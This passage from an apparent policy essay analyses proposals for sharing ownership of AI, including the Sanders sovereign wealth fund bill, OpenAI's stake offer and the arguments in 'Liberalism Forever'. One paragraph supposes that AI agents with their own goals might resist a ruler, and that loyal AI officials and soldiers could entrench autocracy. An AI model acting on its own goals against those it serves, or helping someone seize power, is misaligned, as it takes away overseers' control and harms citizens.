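This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but gives little reason to expect it. Trammell and Ho make this point themselves by imagining robot owners who give money to everyone else every year because each owner cooperates only with others who give. In theory, that arrangement could also last forever, but a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

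Today's pensioners can also vote, and voting seems to have mattered a great deal for the Sudeten Germans' claims in Bonn and Prague. But those expellees also worked and paid taxes in West Germany, so their case doesn't isolate the effect of voting. The main disagreement is whether elections would still constrain a government that didn't need its voters' work, taxes or obedience.

Trammell and Ho sketch an extreme substitute for the strike, in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and can shut it down. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly. But it would give citizens back the physical control that tenant farmers had over an asset others needed.

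### The case for keeping existing institutions

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democratic government are the best tools for the far future, including one with AGI. They compare predictions of permanent oligarchy to Karl Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. Instead, wages rose and democracies built welfare states. Goldstein and Salib don't defend every current law, and they accept that institutions may need radical changes, but they think democracies can make those changes.

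They also argue that initial shares need not last. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves assets to the people who can use them best, and an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. They make this argument about resources in space. They warn that collective ownership there would weaken the incentive to use resources well and that very small holdings would be hard to combine, and both warnings apply to AI capital too.

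But trade pays the original owner. Suppose a data centre is worth $100 million to its owner and $150 million to a more capable operator. The owner will sell it for a price between those amounts, so the more capable operator gets the data centre and the first owner gets richer. When American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911, Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies. Goldstein and Salib themselves cite the idea that if AI made bargaining almost free, the main remaining question would be who starts with what, which is a reason to care about the first shares.

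Their better answer is redistribution. If AI displaced most workers, a majority of voters would demand help to avoid starving. *Liberalism Forever*, Forethought's podcast episode about the paper, describes their view that inequality is a comparatively boring problem with a known solution, taxes and transfers.

That solution would need new taxes. A 30 percent tax on labour income collects 18 percent of national income when labour receives 60 percent of it, but only 1.5 percent if labour's share falls to 5 percent. Korinek and Lockwood think consumption taxes could replace much of the lost revenue while people remain the main consumers. If AI systems later absorbed most resources, the state would have to tax their capital directly, at around 4 percent a year in a simple version of the model. An existing parliament could pass either tax if it still controlled the government.

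Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state living on AI profits could neglect its citizens, as some oil-funded governments do. Goldstein and Salib also reject this comparison, arguing that the classic theory of oil states concerns governments that live on income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still need the owners' cooperation, and redistribution would let more people become owners. They add that Norway has both large oil wealth and a responsive government.

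This reply depends on who owns the AI. If a thousand people owned nearly all of it, the government would need them to keep paying, and everyone else would gain no leverage. People living on transfers could buy shares only if the transfers were large enough to save from. The reply is therefore strongest where ownership is already broad, which is what a reset would try to achieve.

Goldstein and Salib argue that even if one private company owned all the AI, a democratic majority could easily tax or seize it. They draw on a theory in which leaders try to please the people whose support keeps them in power. Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend. A leader who needs 5 million supporters can give each of them only $200, so it is cheaper to please them with schools and roads that everyone can use. A leader who needs 1,000 officials and generals can give each $100,000 and still have nine-tenths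 of the budget left.

AGI could reduce or even remove a leader's need for human supporters. In the Forethought episode, Goldstein and Salib discuss how loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive in this way. A majority can vote to seize a company, but someone has to carry out the order, and by then the police might be using AI supplied by that company. In the paper, they reply that AI agents may have their own goals and may resist a ruler, which is possible but not something citizens can rely on.

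Democracies built their welfare states while companies needed workers and armies needed soldiers, so that history can't show what would happen without those needs. Goldstein and Salib doubt that human labour would become worthless. They argue that if AIs couldn't do all the valuable work available, companies would still pay people to do some of it, perhaps very well. But they concede that wages could fall if AI and people competed for the same scarce land or energy.

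They also warn that if every AI system had one vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters and buy an election. They suggest constitutional limits, such as capping the total share of votes AIs could cast, or denying the vote to AIs built to obey a particular person.

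## Current proposals for sharing ownership of AI

Goldstein and Salib would leave AI companies in private hands and rely on taxes and transfers. Others want the public to own part of the industry. In the United States, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI have all shown interest in this idea, although they mean very different things by it.

### From cash to capital

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. A universal basic income gives the least, because citizens get cash and influence companies only through the politicians they elect. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives citizens the shares themselves, perhaps with limits on selling.

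Suppose a basic income, a public fund and shares owned by citizens each pay $1,000 a year. Parliament can end the basic income by cutting it from the budget. It can also stop the fund's payments, but the fund still owns its shares, so a later parliament can resume the payments. If citizens own the shares themselves, the state would have to tax or seize the property of millions of voters to stop the dividends.

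The ranking is rough. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of separate small holdings would.

They also ask why the state should hand out capital rather than cash that people could use to buy it, and compare this to the choice between food stamps and money. One reason is that people might save too little, having grown up expecting to live on wages. Another is that a large fund might invest more cheaply than individuals can. A third is that concentrated ownership could endanger everyone, including people who sold their shares voluntarily. This last reason seems the most important, because a seller receives the full price of his shares but bears almost none of the political harm the sale causes.

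Korinek and Lockwood think broad shareholding should be arranged before wages fall. They group sovereign wealth funds and universal basic capital with windfall clauses, which are companies' voluntary promises to share exceptional profits. They treat these measures as insurance because nobody knows how AI will turn out.

A worker who earns $50,000 a year and owns $10,000 of AI shares is partly insured against AI lowering her wage. If AI halves her wage and makes the shares worth ten times as much, a 5 percent return on them brings in $5,000 a year, a fifth of her lost wages. She would need $50,000 of shares today to replace the whole loss. If AI falls short of expectations and the shares halve in value, she loses $5,000 once and keeps her job.

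Korinek and Lockwood add that shareholding avoids the harm done by taxing the normal return on capital, which is the minimum return investors need to invest. This is clearly true when a fund buys its shares at the market price, but less clear when it takes them without paying, which is a capital levy.

### How the Sanders bill would work

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. The bill's text sets out these steps:

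1. A company owes the tax if it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations.
2. A company with other business must separate it from the AI business within 90 days. Only the AI company owes the tax.
3. The AI company issues new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury holds half of every class of shares.
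4. The shares go into a fund. A commission of seven people votes them and appoints directors to the companies' boards.
5. Each year Congress may spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on payments to Americans and on needs such as health care and housing.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $1,000 each. If it issues another 100 million to the Treasury without payment, each share is then worth $500. Russian managers used this method, called dilution, to squeeze out other shareholders, but the bill would dilute every owner openly and in proportion.

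Taking a fixed fraction of a company's shares avoids having to value the company, which was a problem in most past resets. The bill covers chips, data centres and robots as well as AI models, which is another advantage if hardware owners collect most of the income, as they may in the factor-share model.

The tax is less of a one-time event than its sponsor suggests, because whenever a company later issues shares, it must give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is then worth $210 billion, of which the new investors hold $10 billion, the fund $105 billion, and the earlier private owners $95 billion. The earlier owners have lost $5 billion, in effect a 50 percent tax on the new money.

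This rule would stop the public's share from shrinking as other owners put in new capital. It would also give companies a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares, and make it more expensive to pay employees in stock.

Insiders could probably gain most easily when the AI business is separated. The bill has no rule for dividing assets and debts between the two companies. Managers know which patents and contracts will be valuable, so they could leave those and most of the cash in the company that owes nothing, and load the AI company with debt. The Treasury could write rules against this, but 90 days is very little time to check a company the size of Google. Czech managers had a similar advantage when they wrote the privatization plans for their own firms.

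The bill is stricter about other kinds of avoidance. Buying back shares would not reduce the tax, a company that underpaid would owe 60 percent instead of 50, and many companies that moved their legal home abroad would still count as American. But the tax would apply to companies as they are 90 days after the bill becomes law, so they could pay out large dividends before then. The German 50 percent levy prevented this by using a past date.

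### Who would control the fund

The president would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

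Sanders's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes the lists as bipartisan. This overstates how bipartisan they are, since the majority leader and the Speaker normally belong to the parties that control their chambers. For five of the seats, they must consult senior committee members from both parties but don't have to follow their advice. A party that held the presidency and both chambers could pick all seven commissioners, as long as three of them were not its members.

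With half the votes, the commission would be just short of a majority, so private shareholders could block it if they all voted the same way, which hardly ever happens in a company with thousands of owners. The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this reduced profits, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

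The commissioners would therefore have great power over companies without a personal share in the profits, like the managers of the Czech investment funds. The bill guards against tunnelling better than Czech law did, because commissioners could not own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after leaving, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter.

### What the fund would pay

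Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and that a 5 percent dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each for about 342 million people. But this leaves nothing for running costs or for the health care and housing that the bill would fund from the same money.

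The source of the cash is less clear. Fast-growing companies tend to reinvest their profits. If the AI companies paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $205 a person. The commission could sell shares to make up the difference, but under the bill no payment may require a sale. It could also push for higher dividends. Because private shareholders would own the other half of the companies, total dividends would have to reach $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

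The payments would also rise and fall with the stock market. If AI shares fell by 40 percent, the fund would shrink to $4.2 trillion and the payment to about $610. The press release claims that the companies would bear any losses, not the government. Taxpayers would have put in no cash, but a fund that owned half the shares would bear half the loss.

Sanders compares his fund with those of Norway and Alaska. By the bill's figures, Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 Alaska's governor roughly halved the dividend, and the state's supreme court allowed it. Sanders's dividend would also be vulnerable to political cuts, because the bill only authorises the spending and Congress would have to approve the money every year.

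Congress is not close to passing the bill. It had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Columbia Gorge News, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law under Republican control. In mid-August, BillTrack50 still listed only one sponsor and no action since the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 2027.

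Even if the proposal passed, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* warned in August. The American Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but not to refund taxes. The case might therefore depend on whether judges considered the transfer of half a company to be a tax.

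### What the AI companies offer

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, among ideas that *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reports that it would hold diversified long-term assets in AI companies and the broader economy. That is safer than owning only AI companies, but it would pay less if those companies came to earn most of the economy's profits.

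OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used to be better known for supporting cash payments. He helped fund an American trial that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. But as early as 2021 he wrote an essay proposing to tax large companies 2.5 percent of their value each year, payable in shares, and to distribute money and shares to every adult. If nobody sold, the public would own 40 percent of those companies after 20 years and half after about 27. Unlike the German levy, this tax would not shrink relative to owners' wealth as the economy grew.

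Altman's current offer is much smaller. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government 5 percent of its shares. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion, and the government would pay no cash for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* adds that Altman wants every leading American AI developer to give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's. A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

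A 5 percent stake in OpenAI is worth about $125 for each American. If the stake paid out 5 percent of its value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave a 5 percent stake, the annual payment would be about $100 per person, a tenth of what Sanders promises.

Trump said in June that a government stake could be "a partnership with the American public". According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, officials have discussed putting AI shares either in a sovereign wealth fund or in Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Using these accounts would come close to universal basic capital, but unless the rules changed, it would leave out adults, the people whose jobs are at risk.

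In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may give away shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A discussion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that Altman wants government contracts or Trump's friendship in return.

These suspicions are plausible. An owner who gives up 5 percent of his shares gains if friendlier policies raise the company's value by more than 5.3 percent, while one who gives up half needs the value to double to break even. The Sanders bill may also make small offers more attractive. An owner who sees more than a 10 percent chance of losing half his shares does better on average by giving away 5 percent, provided that this removes the threat.

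Some companies may also offer stakes under pressure. CBS News reports in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that Intel gave the government a 10 percent stake in August 2025, days after Trump called for its chief executive to resign.

### Can an owner still regulate?

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but oppose his plan for a sovereign wealth fund that owns shares in AI companies. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* on Schneier's website, they argue that a government with such shares would want to relax rules, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI even where it is a bad idea, because these could raise the shares' value. They point to Norway, where the state fund's shares in oil companies do not seem to have made those companies greener, and where dependence on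 oil has held back climate policy.

This problem grows with the size of the stake. If the government blocked a dangerous model and OpenAI lost 10 percent of its value, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4 billion, which should not sway a government that spends trillions. But if a strict safety law reduced the value of the whole industry by 10 percent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and each American would lose about $100 a year, enough for voters to notice.

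Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax the energy that data centres use and have public institutions build AI models to compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model, though they admit it does not seriously compete with the best private models on performance.

But taxes create much the same conflict. A government that taxes profits at 25% gains 25 cents from each extra dollar of profit, as it would if it owned a quarter of the shares. An energy tax gives a government a reason to welcome bigger data centres. Norway earns most of its oil money from taxes and its direct ownership of oil fields, so its experience is better evidence against depending on one industry than against owning shares.

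Some critics fear that the government would care too little about profits. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that federal directors with a single agenda could sit on the boards of rival companies and coordinate them. The bill forbids such coordination, but directors with identical instructions may push their companies in the same direction without consulting each other.

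Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a more basic objection, reported in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. He argues that the government, which buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, cannot be a neutral regulator if it also owns part of them. He also rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska, because their funds came from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

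Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from humanity's books, art and computer code. This gives the public some claim, but engineers and investors also contributed, so it does not explain why the public should get exactly half. People outside the United States also created much of that material, but they would get nothing from his fund.

### The proposals side by side

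The table compares the proposals on features that mattered in past resets. The column on universal basic capital describes a general design because no bill specifies its details.

| | Basic income | Sanders bill | OpenAI's 5 percent offer | Universal basic capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone have to value the companies? | No | Not for the transfer, but for the yearly payout | Not if it gives a fixed share | Yes, if the state buys the shares |
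| Payment to present owners | None | None | No cash; perhaps political favours | Market price if the state buys; otherwise none |
| Who votes the shares | Present owners | Seven commissioners | Undecided | Citizens, unless the shares carry no votes |
| Can holders sell? | They hold no shares | The fund can; citizens cannot | Undecided | Depends on the limits chosen |
| Who is left out | People abroad | People abroad | People abroad; adults too, if the shares go to Trump Accounts | People abroad; perhaps later generations |
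| Who can undo it | Any later parliament | Congress or the courts | Depends on the agreement | The state, by taking voters' property; citizens, by selling |

Sanders and his critics mostly argue from the examples of oil funds, pension funds and the government's current shareholdings. They do not mention land reform, vouchers or payments to slaveholders, so the comparisons with those cases are inferences.

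### Should people be able to sell their shares?

A ban on selling would protect people who need money quickly. Suppose everyone receives shares worth $20,000 that pay $1,000 a year. Someone behind on the rent might sell them for $12,000 if many others were selling too. He would then have no income from capital for the rest of his life, and if wages had disappeared, he could not earn the money back. Poor Russians sold their vouchers cheaply in much the same way.

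The ban on sales would also protect everyone else. If most people sold to the same few buyers, ownership would soon be as concentrated as before, and the public might have to pay for another reset with less political power than it had the first time.

Investors who distrust a company's managers can normally sell their shares, which lowers the share price and may lead someone to buy the company and replace the managers. Citizens who couldn't sell their shares would have only their votes, and one vote among millions has almost no effect. They also couldn't move their money out of a failing industry or use it to start a business.

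Bans are also hard to enforce. Hundreds of thousands of Korean households passed on their land informally despite the restrictions. A lender could get around a ban on selling AI shares by taking a claim on future dividends. Trammell and Ho mention that a government could forbid people from borrowing against a basic income, as American law already does for Social Security, and the same rule could cover dividends.

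One compromise would let people move their shares between diversified funds but not turn them into cash. They could then leave a bad fund manager without losing their capital. The state would still have to supervise the funds closely, since free choice did not protect the hundreds of thousands of Czechs who chose Viktor Kožený's funds.

### Should a state fund hold the shares?

Small shareholders have little reason to supervise managers, but a state fund with half the shares can afford to hire experts and can appoint directors. It can also give the same payment to everyone, including children born after the reset, who would get nothing from a one-time distribution of shares.

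But whoever controlled the state would also control the fund. A government can already regulate AI companies, but it usually has to pass a law or follow a public procedure, and courts can review the result. Sanders's commissioners could change what a company does by voting at a shareholders' meeting or instructing its directors. If AI companies became as powerful as many people expect, half their shareholder votes would be very valuable to a party that wanted to stay in office.

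The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, who told Semafor that the US government's growing stakes in the AI supply chain could be "an important point of leverage for a future president of either party". Cato opposes these stakes, while Farrar was arguing for stronger regulation, so people on both sides see that the stakes could give a president leverage.

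The federal government has announced or completed deals for stakes in 41 companies, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, though 22 of those deals had only been announced. When Congress created a $700 billion fund to rescue banks in 2008, it also set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the present holdings have no such supervision. Trump ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Congress has not created one.

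A fund without votes would give less power to whoever controlled it, but it would have no protection against managers who diverted profits. Several funds with separately chosen boards might be safer. Poland's mass privatization used fifteen funds, whereas Sanders's bill would put everything under one commission.

### Should present owners get paid?

Owners are less likely to fight a transfer if they are paid for it. The Sanders bill would take half of AI company owners' shares without payment. An owner would accept this only if he saw at least a 50 percent chance of losing everything otherwise, by the reasoning that helped to explain Britain's bargain with slaveholders. Few owners can think the risk is that high today, so they would probably resist by lobbying, suing and threatening to build elsewhere.

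There is also a case for protecting small investors. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that technology companies associated with AI make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A worker with $100,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks the index therefore has about $40,000 in these companies. If they worked only on AI, she would lose $20,000, and annual payments of $1,000 would take about twenty years to make up the loss. Her actual loss would be smaller, because most of these companies have other businesses that the tax wouldn't affect. Many Americans own no shares and would gain from the first payment.

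Paying shareholders in full would leave little to share. If the government borrowed $7 trillion at 4.5 percent to buy the shares, interest would cost $315 billion a year. That would leave $35 billion of the $350 billion payout, or about $100 a person. The public would also be making a large bet with borrowed money. It would gain $14 trillion if the shares tripled in value, but if they halved, it would owe $3.5 trillion more than they were worth.

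The former owners would also have $7 trillion to invest in other assets or spend on politics. This matters more than it did in 1833, because planters who received compensation still needed people to work for them, while former AI company owners who invested theirs in robots might not. If the companies took other people's work without permission, as the bill claims, compensation would reward the owners for it.

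The government could compensate shareholders on a sliding scale, paying small ones in full and large ones very little, as Hungary did for confiscated property. This would protect most retirement savings at moderate cost. But it would do little to win over the founders and large investors, who have the most to lose and the most money to spend on stopping the law.
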